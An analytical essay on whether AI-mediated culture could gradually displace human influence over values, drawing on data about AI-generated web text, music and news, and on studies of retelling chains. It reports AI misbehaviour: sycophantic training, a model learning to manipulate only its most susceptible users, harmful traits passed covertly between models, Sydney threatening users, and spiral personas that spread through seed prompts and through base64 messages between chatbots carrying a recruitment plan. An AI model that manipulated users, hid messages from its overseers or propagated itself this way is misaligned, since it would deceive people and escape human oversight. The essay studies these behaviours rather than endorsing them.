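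Richerson and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters. The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, had different customs about bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family gives to the bride's. The Nuer customs helped them maintain larger tribes and bring more fighters to a dispute. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly and absorbed many Dinka into their tribes. These customs served the Nuer as a group and harmed the Dinka. The example doesn't show whether a young Nuer man who owed the cattle, or the woman he married, was better off.

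Future generations are in an even weaker position than the Dinka, because they can't resist at all. A way of life based on burning coal and oil made several generations much richer and left the warming to later ones. It could spread without the people who lived that way suffering most of the harm.

What people want is also partly a product of their culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a main source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They reply that one can still study how a cultural pattern affects people's welfare. This is reasonable, but it replaces their original test of what people want with a test of what is good for them. A mother who bound her daughter's feet might have said sincerely that she wanted to, so foot-binding clearly fails only the second test.

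The record therefore supports premise 1 most strongly for the survival of communities, less strongly for the welfare of individuals, and least for the interests of people without power, outsiders and future generations. People whom human-carried culture served badly may reasonably ask how much control they would lose.

### A floor under the worst outcomes

Premise 1 has two versions, and the evidence bears on them differently. In the strong version, customs that improve people's lives replace those that don't over time. A thousand years of footbinding is hard to reconcile with this, though the Fijian taboos show that it sometimes happens under favourable conditions.

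The weak version is only that there is a limit to how harmful a culture can be and still survive, because a culture carried solely by people can't outlast them all. This is true almost by definition, and footbinding doesn't contradict it, since the women lived and had children. But the limit allows a great deal of harm. A participant in the discussion of *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* mentioned Shakahola in Kenya, where hundreds of a preacher's followers died, many of them by starvation, in a case that came to light in 2023. The limit didn't protect them, and only meant that the doctrine lost believers as they died.

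The floor also protects humanity only while there are other communities to carry on. The merging of cultures that Hanson describes makes that less certain, even if people remain the only carriers of culture.

The existential part of the argument needs only the weak version of the claim, that culture's dependence on human carriers limits how much it can harm people, because AI carriers would remove that limit. But removing the limit doesn't make harm likely. To argue that people would lose something in ordinary life, proponents need an intermediate premise, that people's part in passing on culture let them eventually drop customs they had come to reject. The end of footbinding supports this premise, although the practice lasted for centuries.

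### Improving on a poor baseline

If human-carried culture has such a mixed record, AI might do better. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems can offer patience, teaching and therapy that most people can't easily get from one another. They call a world in which AI makes most culture for human audiences "not obviously bad in and of itself". An accurate AI adviser could have told women on Yasawa which taboos protected them and which were useless. It could have told Chinese families how many of their neighbours also wanted to stop binding feet, which might have ended the custom much sooner.

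To establish this reply, its supporters would have to compare AI-mediated culture with the culture people have now and can still reform, because almost any culture would look good compared with a custom as harmful as footbinding. They would need measures that the new culture couldn't easily redefine, such as child survival, disability, or the considered preferences of people who had lived with and without it. They would also have to look separately at the people with the least power, because the average can improve even when a custom is terrible for a minority.

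It is hardest to show that harm to people would still change what AI systems pass on. On Yasawa, a woman who became ill could warn her daughters. A system trained on whether users like its answers gets no such warning about advice that feels good today but does damage ten years later. Developers could try to build in such feedback, for example by tracking people's health and opinions over many years. Without it, AI-mediated culture might be better than any human culture for decades and still have nothing to stop it from getting worse.

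## How much of culture AI systems now make, select and pass on

Premise 2 is that AI systems can take over the roles people have had in culture. Researchers can now measure part of this. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide cultural evolution into three processes. Variation is the existence of different ideas and practices, which people and machines both add to by inventing and recombining. Transmission passes these variants from one individual to another. Selection makes some variants more common than others because people adopt them more often. They use "machine culture" for anything that machines generate or mediate, including a human song that a ranking system recommends. Premise 2 requires more than this, namely that AI systems do what people used to do.

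### AI's share of new text and music

The most careful estimate for the web, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The researchers ran AI detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

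Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a lower figure. Pew ran one of the same detectors on 490,000 English-language pages and found signs of AI in about 10 per cent of .com pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5 per cent. Pew did not correct for AI text that the detector missed, which probably explains some of the difference. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Pew found signs of AI in more than a third. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random sample.

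*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. A detector classified 9.1 per cent as partly or wholly AI-written. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector, but independent tests have also found that it rarely flags human writing. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

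AI's share of production is highest in music. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of the music it receives. In April it received about 75,000 a day, or 44 per cent of the total, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

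### The gap between production and attention

These figures count what AI systems produce, but premise 2 depends more on what people pay attention to, because a song that nobody hears doesn't change anyone's values. On Deezer, AI-generated tracks get only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Even that overstates how much people listen to them, because Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of these streams in 2025 were fraudulent, usually faked to collect royalties. If the same is true in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Similarly, AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that more than a third of tracks delivered to Apple Music are fully AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5 per cent of listening.

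AI produces about half of newly uploaded music, but judging by what people listen to, human musicians have lost almost none of their audience. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because every upload is new while streams include songs from many decades. If new releases got a quarter of all streams, AI's share of genuine listening to new music would be four times its share of all genuine listening, or 0.6 to 1.8 per cent, which is still far below half.

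Many listeners can't tell AI music from human music, so their taste may not protect human musicians. In a 2025 survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97 per cent of 9,000 people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Deezer attributes the low share to its own measures, which include keeping the AI tracks it detects out of recommendations and editorial playlists. The company has an interest in saying so, and the share may also be low because many of the tracks were never meant for human listeners. But if Deezer is even partly right, a change in company policy could raise the share.

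AI music also reaches more people than its share of streams suggests. Deezer (2026) looked at the libraries of over 53,000 people who joined in October and found that nearly 57 per cent had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none in their playlists. One track among hundreds is a small part of anyone's listening and may go unnoticed, so the two findings together suggest that most people hear a little AI music without knowing it.

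The gap is much smaller on the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which estimates how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. In the highest tier, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 per cent in the lowest. Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of by number of pages gives an overall share of roughly 16 to 21 per cent, depending on the exact figures for the middle tiers. Links are only a rough guide to what people read, but AI text clearly appears on pages that people visit.

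| | AI's share of what is produced | AI's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, much of it fraudulent |
| Music on Apple Music | over a third | under 0.5% of listening |
| Web pages | 24% | roughly 16–21%, using links as a proxy |

AI use is also less common in newspapers with more readers. Russell and colleagues found it in 9.3 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and in 1.7 per cent at larger ones. But in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, they found AI text in 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7 per cent of news articles. Senators and chief executives were among the opinion writers. An opinion piece in a national newspaper probably does more to shape norms than a local weather report, so these few pieces could matter more than the many AI-written articles in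 small papers.

### Ranking systems and human rules

AI has played a large part in selecting culture for longer than it has in producing it. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks have become the most common way to get news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the figures as 54 per cent for these networks, 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own websites and apps. The survey counted people who use each source for news at all, not how much of their news comes from it. Ranking systems choose much of what people see on social media and video networks, but these systems respond to what people follow and click on.

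Chatbots are also starting to judge sources for people. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 33 per cent of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. Since about 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, that is only about 3 per cent of the public. This kind of selection differs from ranking posts because people are asking the system what to trust.

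It can be hard to say whether a person or a machine made a selection. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer's detector removed more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations by applying a rule that people at the company had made. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that would include the share of curation decisions people make. If each removal counted as a decision, the detector would have made more than 42 million and Deezer's managers only one. This seems misleading, because the managers could reverse all the removals by changing the rule. It would be better to measure whether people understand the rule and can still change it.

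By that standard, people have recently gained some control over music. Deezer plans to introduce an option to exclude AI tracks from search before the end of 2026. The Ankler reports that Apple Music will put a "Made With AI" label on tracks and that Spotify plans to label AI artists. Apple's label relies on the companies supplying the music to disclose their use of AI, which those committing fraud are unlikely to do.

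### Chatbots as a source of news and advice

The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Use ranges from 17 per cent in the youngest age group to 5 per cent in the oldest. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that use isn't rising in the UK or the US.

These numbers leave out people who read the AI summaries above search results, so they understate how much news AI systems pass on. They also don't show how much of the original story reaches readers. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, but 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the source, so probably more than half of users rely mostly on the chatbot's version.

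General use is much higher, with about half of American adults using AI chatbots and 24 per cent doing so every day, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified more than a million conversations and found that nearly three in ten messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how to do something. Only about 2 per cent concerned relationships or personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at the time, so that share amounted to more than 300 million messages a week.

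### Replacing people and mediating between them

An AI system mediates when it carries, edits, translates or ranks something one person made for another. It replaces someone when it does a job a person would otherwise have done and nobody checks the result. The argument about culture depends mainly on replacement, but most available figures combine the two.

In newspapers, it's hard to separate the culture AI makes from the culture it passes on. Russell and colleagues classified about 5 per cent of articles as wholly AI-generated and 4 per cent as mixed. A mixed article may come from a reporter who had a model tidy two paragraphs. Even when an article is wholly AI-generated, a person may have chosen the subject, supplied the facts and approved the text. The researchers also found AI text in 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, compared with 8 per cent in English. Most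 of the AI articles in other languages were in Spanish, and the researchers suggest that local bilingual papers are using AI for translation. If so, AI is often passing on the work of English-speaking reporters to Spanish-speaking readers.

The board game Go is a clearer but limited case of replacement. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of professional play barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the AI system AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of its moves and invented others that neither people nor AlphaGo had played. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game without studying any human games. AI became a source of new variants, but people still decided which ones to adopt and taught them to one another. Go players can also see quickly whether a new move helps them win, which isn't possible with a new norm about marriage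 or politics.

### The view that large models are a cultural technology

Sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists who study large AI models disagree about whether the models take part in culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it's a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know, though the market is not an agent. A language model similarly summarises a huge body of human writing. On this view, if a quarter of the text on the web is AI-generated, people are writing that text with a new tool.

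This view fits much of the evidence. People upload AI songs to make money, and newspapers use AI to save work. It also corrects a tendency to treat every AI-written page as something an AI system decided to say. But it is a weaker objection to premise 2 than it first appears. Markets are not participants either, and they still produce results that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on people losing their part in making and choosing culture, whether or not what replaces them counts as a participant. Unlike the printing press, AI can also write a new pamphlet to suit each reader.

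Both descriptions may be partly right. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, call AI a cultural and social technology with dynamics of its own. They describe a model as both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it", and accept that these roles are in tension. Evans is an author of both papers. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, similarly describe AI as both generating culture and controlling what gets through.

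The best evidence against the purely technological view would be culture that AI systems passed among themselves with no human reader, and that lasted, changed and later influenced people. If AI-made culture instead followed what people supplied and requested, and stopped developing when people stopped taking part, Farrell and his co-authors would be right on this point.

Deezer's fraudulent streams look like such a case, since software often plays AI songs that nobody hears. But the software passes nothing on, because it neither learns from the songs nor makes new ones. Training data are a closer match. Visokay and colleagues point out that the web is the largest source of text for training language models, and about four-fifths of the growth in AI text has come from its least connected sites. A model can therefore learn from AI-written pages that almost no one has read. Developers still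 filter the data and decide how to train the model, and it isn't clear how much of what gets through affects people's values and not just the model's style. Networks where AI agents post to one another, such as Moltbook, offer a more direct test, but it is still unknown whether agents pass on lasting culture to one another on a large scale without people's involvement.

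## What pulls AI-mediated culture away from human preferences

Premise 3 is that AI systems don't reproduce human taste exactly, and that the culture that spreads is the kind that suits the systems and the objectives they serve. If they did reproduce it exactly, they could write and rank most of what people read without changing anyone's values. At least six causes could pull culture away from human preferences, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. They also differ in who gains and in whether consumers could stop the drift by choosing something else. Davidson's objection depends on whether consumers could stop it, because he expects that remaining the main consumers of culture will protect people.

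### Training for approval and engagement

The raters whose scores guide a language model's training like answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a mistake to one that corrected it. Models trained to predict human ratings sometimes favored such answers too, so training on ratings from either people or these models teaches a language model to agree.

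In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and praised bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company said it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though a few expert testers had said that something felt off.

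Ranking systems have a similar problem when they optimize for engagement, which can differ from what users say they want. Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm chose more angry posts and more posts that attacked political opponents, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose.

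This drift benefits the companies, which earn more when people use their products more. Consumer choice is a weak remedy because the systems learn from those choices. Someone may pick the flattering answer every time and still wish, a year later, that they had heard more criticism. Public complaint did work against the GPT-4o update, but its flattery was obvious and reached nearly every user. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that a model could learn to manipulate only the most susceptible 2 per cent. It would behave normally with everyone else, so most users would have no reason to complain.

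### Small biases in retelling

A system trained for no objective of this kind could still change culture by repeatedly passing it on with small errors. The theory comes from research on how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners. Each learner hears some sentences from the previous one, infers which language probably produced them, and produces sentences for the next. All learners start with the same prior, meaning how probable they consider each language before hearing anything. Each learner combines the prior with the evidence using Bayes' rule, then picks a language at random in proportion to the resulting probabilities.

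Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chance of a learner speaking a given language eventually equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The original sentences enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step. The core of the proof is one equation, in which h is a language and d the sentences a learner hears:

P(h) = Σ P(h | d) × P(d), summed over all possible d

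If the languages in use already occur in the proportions of the prior, learners hear each sentence as often as they expect to, so their beliefs stay the same on average. The next generation's languages therefore occur in the same proportions. The chain settles at these proportions as long as there is no language that learners can adopt but never leave.

This result holds only under certain conditions. If learners always pick the single most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much they hear. If they learn from several people at once, the outcome matches the prior less closely. The result also assumes that all learners have the same prior, which is unrealistic for people but much closer to true for a million copies of one AI model. It is less clear whether language models choose at random in the required way, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method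 for identifying those that do. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of learners to estimate models' priors, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

An example with made-up numbers shows how a minority of AI retellings can matter. Suppose an idea exists in two variants, A and B. When people retell it, A turns into B 1 per cent of the time and B turns into A 3 per cent of the time. The shares stop changing once as many retellings turn A into B as turn B into A. A's share is then the rate at which B becomes A divided by the sum of both rates, which is 3 / (1 + 3), or 75 per cent. Now suppose that AI systems turn A into B 10 per cent of the time and B into A 5 per cent of the time.

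| Share of retellings by AI | A becomes B | B becomes A | Long-run share of A | Retellings needed to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 75% | 17 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 3.4% | about 55% | 11 |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 33% | 4 |

AI does only a fifth of the retelling, but it moves A's share almost half of the way from 75 to 33 per cent because it alters the idea more often than people do. If AI had the same preference for B but altered the idea only as often as people do, A's share would still be 67 per cent. A system's effect therefore depends on how faithfully it copies as well as on which version it favours.

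People could counter this by correcting B to A when they see it. To keep A at 75 per cent when AI does a fifth of the retelling, they would have to raise the rate at which B becomes A from 3.4 to 8.4 per cent. If AI did all the retelling, they would have to raise it from 5 to 30 per cent. But A isn't necessarily better than B. A human bias put A at 75 per cent, and AI might be replacing a human mistake.

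### What happens in chains of language models

Experiments with real models find a similar pull. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 retellings, using six models that are now old. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each property they measured, they estimated the value the texts were moving toward and the strength of the pull. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull, which was weakest when the models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it. Rude or hateful language fell to almost nothing very quickly.

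The results of one retelling were a poor predictor of the results of fifty. A text could be about as hard to read as the original after one retelling but very different by the end. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text at first, but after nine retellings Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Since developers mostly test single answers, they could choose the wrong model for a setting where models build on one another's work.

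In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains with a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They started with a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and marked 26 details, such as names, figures and quotations. After 100 retellings, the story was down to about 50 words and kept 8.8 of the details on average. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, but expressions of doubt typically lasted only one retelling.

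They also tested ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very hesitant to absurdly certain. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ended up near 4.4 after being retold. A balanced article on data privacy began with three points of view and ended with an average of 0.91. The retellings tended to turn disagreements between people into a list of factors to consider, and only 59 per cent still mentioned that every option had a drawback.

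Some of this loss comes from the instruction, which told each model to share "the important parts". People who pass on a story also simplify it and forget where it came from. But people in a human chain have different memories and opinions, whereas every reteller here was a copy of one model. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that mixing models doesn't necessarily help, since adding models or languages to its translation chains often made the distortion worse.

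These experiments give little sign that the drift serves any particular group. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that arguments for and against a policy kept about the same share of their content (0.19 and 0.20). Arguments that people tend to find strong kept more than weak ones (0.25 compared with 0.14), which is a pull toward human judgement. Toxicity also fell, which most people would want, so converging on a model's habits is sometimes an improvement.

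Consumer choice is unlikely to correct the less welcome changes. Readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study found the retold texts more polished and credible, though they remembered fewer facts from them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found a similar conflict in fiction. Either people or AI carried out each of six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising stories. Human judges rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were more alike. A reader who picks the best story each time would pick AI and unintentionally help to make fiction more uniform.

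Li and colleagues also found that one person could restore some of the lost variety. When a human planned the story and AI did everything else, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied, and the extra variety remained after the later AI stages. A human writer or reviewer in the middle made much less difference. A human reviser near the end added variety but lowered the creativity ratings. If this holds beyond short fiction, the stage at which people take part in making culture may matter more than how much of it they make.

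The need to be understood also limits drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) discusses experiments in which people passed artificial languages along a chain. The languages decayed when participants only had to reproduce them, but developed a useful structure when participants also had to communicate with them. AI retelling should therefore do least damage where someone has to act on the message and can tell if it is wrong, which is rarely the case for political and moral ideas.

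### Models' taste for text by models

AI systems also choose between texts when they recommend products, shortlist applicants or pick sources for an answer. *AI-AI Bias* (2024; later version in PNAS, 2025), by Walter Laurito and colleagues including Kulveit, tested whether they choose fairly. Models saw two descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one by a person and one by a model, and had to pick one item. They tended to pick the item a model had described.

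The models' preference could mean that GPT-4 writes better descriptions, so the researchers gave similar pairs to people who didn't know who had written what. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28 per cent of the time, but its abstracts for scientific papers 60 per cent of the time. The test was small, with roughly 200 choices behind each figure, but it suggests that models and people disagree about advertising copy and perhaps agree about abstracts.

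*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analyzed the same data and found no sign that models prefer their own writing to other models' writing. The bias is therefore less likely to give one company's products an advantage. It would instead benefit people who have AI write for them, which would give everyone else a reason to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect human creators to cater to AI tastes much as they already cater to recommendation algorithms.

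The bias may not extend to every task. Chen and colleagues found that models answering factual questions from supplied passages were influenced by a passage's accuracy but not by its source. Tan and colleagues, however, found that models relied too much on AI-generated passages when these conflicted with retrieved ones.

When an assistant draws up a shortlist, its user never sees the options it left out and so can't choose them. Even readers who see both versions may not do much to correct the bias. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that raters showed little preference between human and AI text when it was unlabeled. Companies could fairly easily reduce the bias by testing for it, and they have some reason to, because a shopping assistant that recommends products for how their descriptions are written will disappoint customers.

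### Output that returns as training data

The first three causes become more persistent if AI output shapes later AI systems. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* describes a loop in which AI systems suggested putting glue on pizza. Human testing didn't stop the idea, because AI systems took the quantity of glue from the journalist's article and treated the joke as serious. They may have found the article through live search, so the case is better evidence that AI output can reappear in later AI answers than that it changes what models learn.

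Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied the training route directly by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first and the output eventually became useless, which they called model collapse. This resembles convergence on a prior, with errors from each round of training added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the decline stopped if developers kept the original human data and added the new AI text to it. The web is closer to this case because older human pages remain available. Complete collapse therefore looks unlikely, though minority views and unusual styles could still make up a shrinking share of what models learn.

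Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing any list that didn't meet strict formatting rules, they trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time after it, although no list mentioned an animal. In other trials, a tendency to give harmful answers passed from one model to another in the same way.

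The explanation is that training a model to imitate another's output, on any subject, moves its internal settings toward the other model's. If both models started from the same settings, the imitator also picks up traits unrelated to the subject. This effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families.

Subliminal learning is therefore a weak explanation for drift across the whole web, where text from many companies' models mixes with human writing. It better explains drift within one company that trains new models on the output of its old ones. There, a value could pass from model to model without appearing in any text that a reviewer could check. It could spread without benefiting users or the company, and consumers can't reject a value that even the developers don't know about. Of the six causes, this comes closest to a trait spreading because it suits AI systems.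 Personas such as Sydney, the character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, may spread for the same reason.

### Owners' commercial and political choices

Companies also deliberately change what their models say. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. After this training, chains of retelling settled on shorter texts that were harder to read. A single decision by a developer can thus affect every later retelling.

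Some of these choices are political. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 the US government ordered its agencies to buy only language models that meet its own standard of ideological neutrality. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

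A writing assistant that favours one side of an issue can affect what its users think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a survey afterwards also shifted towards it. The study measured opinions straight after a short task, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

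This cause of drift favours owners or the governments that regulate them. It is the least novel of the six, since churches and advertisers did similar things. But they needed many people to cooperate, while a company can change the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users in an afternoon. Owners can also use this power to resist drift, as Deezer says it does by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations.

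Consumer choice is more likely to counter this cause than most of the others. People noticed Grok's behaviour within hours, xAI reversed it, and anyone who disliked it could use another chatbot. But a slight bias on many subjects would be much harder to notice, and switching doesn't help if every available company follows the same law.

### Faster generation and testing

Kulveit and colleagues argue that speed is a danger even if people still decide what spreads. Companies already show different versions of a headline to different users and keep the one that gets the most clicks. AI can write far more versions and predict how people will respond before anyone sees them. Societies have usually learned slowly, through experience, to resist harmful ideas, and they might not keep up.

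The best evidence that language models can be trained to be more persuasive comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. One method was to generate several replies and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Training methods like this made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

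But testing more versions has diminishing returns. If the appeal of different drafts of a message follows a bell curve, the best of ten drafts is about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9, so testing 100,000 times as many drafts only about triples the advantage. Repeated rounds that each start from the previous winner could go further, but would still require accurate information about how people react.

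Speed strengthens whatever objective a system already has, so it favours whoever sets that objective. Sahoo argues that speed, feedback through training data, and the bias of data drawn mostly from a few dominant groups together marginalise other cultures. This is plausible, but Sahoo offers no measurements, and the chain experiments cover only parts of the loop.

Consumers can benefit from faster testing when they can judge the result, as Go players could with AlphaGo's moves. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a similar case, in which people could learn a counterintuitive game strategy from AI players and pass it on. But someone persuaded by a false political claim may never find out it was false.

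## Memes, personas and quasi-religions that began with AI

Premise 3 would be easier to judge with a real case of a belief or character that spread because it suited AI systems. The most discussed candidate is spiralism, a loose quasi-religion about AI consciousness that appeared among chatbot users in 2025, though there are older and newer ones. For all of them, it is hard to tell whether systems and users copied an idea from one another or many systems produced it independently.

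### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot's hidden instructions gave it the code name Sydney, and in long conversations it often turned into a moody character that argued with users and threatened some of them. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Within days of his article, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

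The Sydney character outlasted the product because people had published transcripts that later models could learn from. In 2024 Roose reported that other companies' chatbots seemed hostile to him. Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose!" He suspected that the models had learned this from articles about Sydney. If so, a trait passed from one company's system to another's without anyone intending it. But it spread mostly because people found Sydney interesting enough to write about, and models can imitate any famous character. There is also little sign that Sydney changed what anyone valued.

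### Lopez's account of spiral personas

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on LessWrong in September 2025, began as an attempt to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Over about a month, Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, by hand because an AI assistant might have distorted the record. She concluded that psychosis was the exception, and that many more users had a chatbot that had taken on a character that claimed to be self-aware and kept returning to spirals and recursion. Lopez called these characters spiral personas.

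A typical case began with a user reporting that their ChatGPT had "awakened". The user then started posting on the chatbot's behalf, in messages mostly written by the model and signed by both. The communities call such a pair a dyad. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up that Lopez wrote for a non-profit organisation, about 30 per cent of cases led to some kind of project. Some users spread seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made spores, which describe one persona in enough detail to restart it on another model. Users also founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, many of them openly written to get into the training data of future models.

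In the last stage, some users did little more than copy messages between two chatbots. One such conversation switched to base64, a standard text encoding that people can't easily read. Lopez decoded it and found a pledge of non-violence and a recruitment plan that called for three short posts on X and one Reddit comment a day.

In informal tests, Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT-5, and about half produced the right kind of persona. She then gave several models a message written in emojis and other symbols, told them only that it was intended for an AI, and asked what it meant. Most of their interpretations mentioned minds that should not be confined and the need for community, but they differed on nearly everything else, so such a code would be a poor way to pass on a doctrine.

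Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, then a trickle, then a burst at the start of April. She suspects that a ChatGPT update on 27 March set off the burst. The flattering GPT-4o update of late April, which people often blame, came about three weeks too late to have started it. On 10 April ChatGPT also became able to draw on a user's past chats, which users said had contributed to the effect.

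SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech article that draws on later reporting by The Verge, gives a different chronology. It dates the first case Lopez knows of to November 2024 and the boom to shortly after the late-April update. It's hard to choose between the two chronologies without a count of new cases per week.

### How far to trust the evidence

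Lopez picked the accounts herself from public posts, so her sample favours people eager to publicise their chatbots and excludes anyone who kept a similar persona private. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. But she had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users, so these traits may just be common among people who post about such personas on Reddit.

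Lopez didn't count cases in her original post. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports her later, uncertain estimate that there were about 10,000 at one point in 2025, across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so this would be about one in 19,000 daily users. According to SMARTmania, many of the accounts had almost no audience.

TechRepublic presents CivAI's findings as documenting a similar pattern, but Lopez wrote the CivAI article, so it isn't independent confirmation. Rolling Stone offers better support because, four months before Lopez's post, it interviewed a teacher whose partner had become absorbed in ChatGPT, which called him a "spiral starchild" in its messages. FlowingData's *when ai chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) reproduces the passage. The imagery therefore existed before Lopez named it, although this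 doesn't show how common it was.

### The pattern as the replicator

Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the model as its medium. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, disagrees in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that what reproduces is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern that produced it spreads at users' expense. A pattern might spread especially well if its persona expresses distress about being deleted, because people try to save the persona whether or not anything in the model suffers.

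Douglas applies the trade-off between harm and transmission to four routes.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the person | Harm it can do and still spread |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low |
| Posting and recruiting online | To stay well enough to post | Higher, and a public breakdown may even attract attention |
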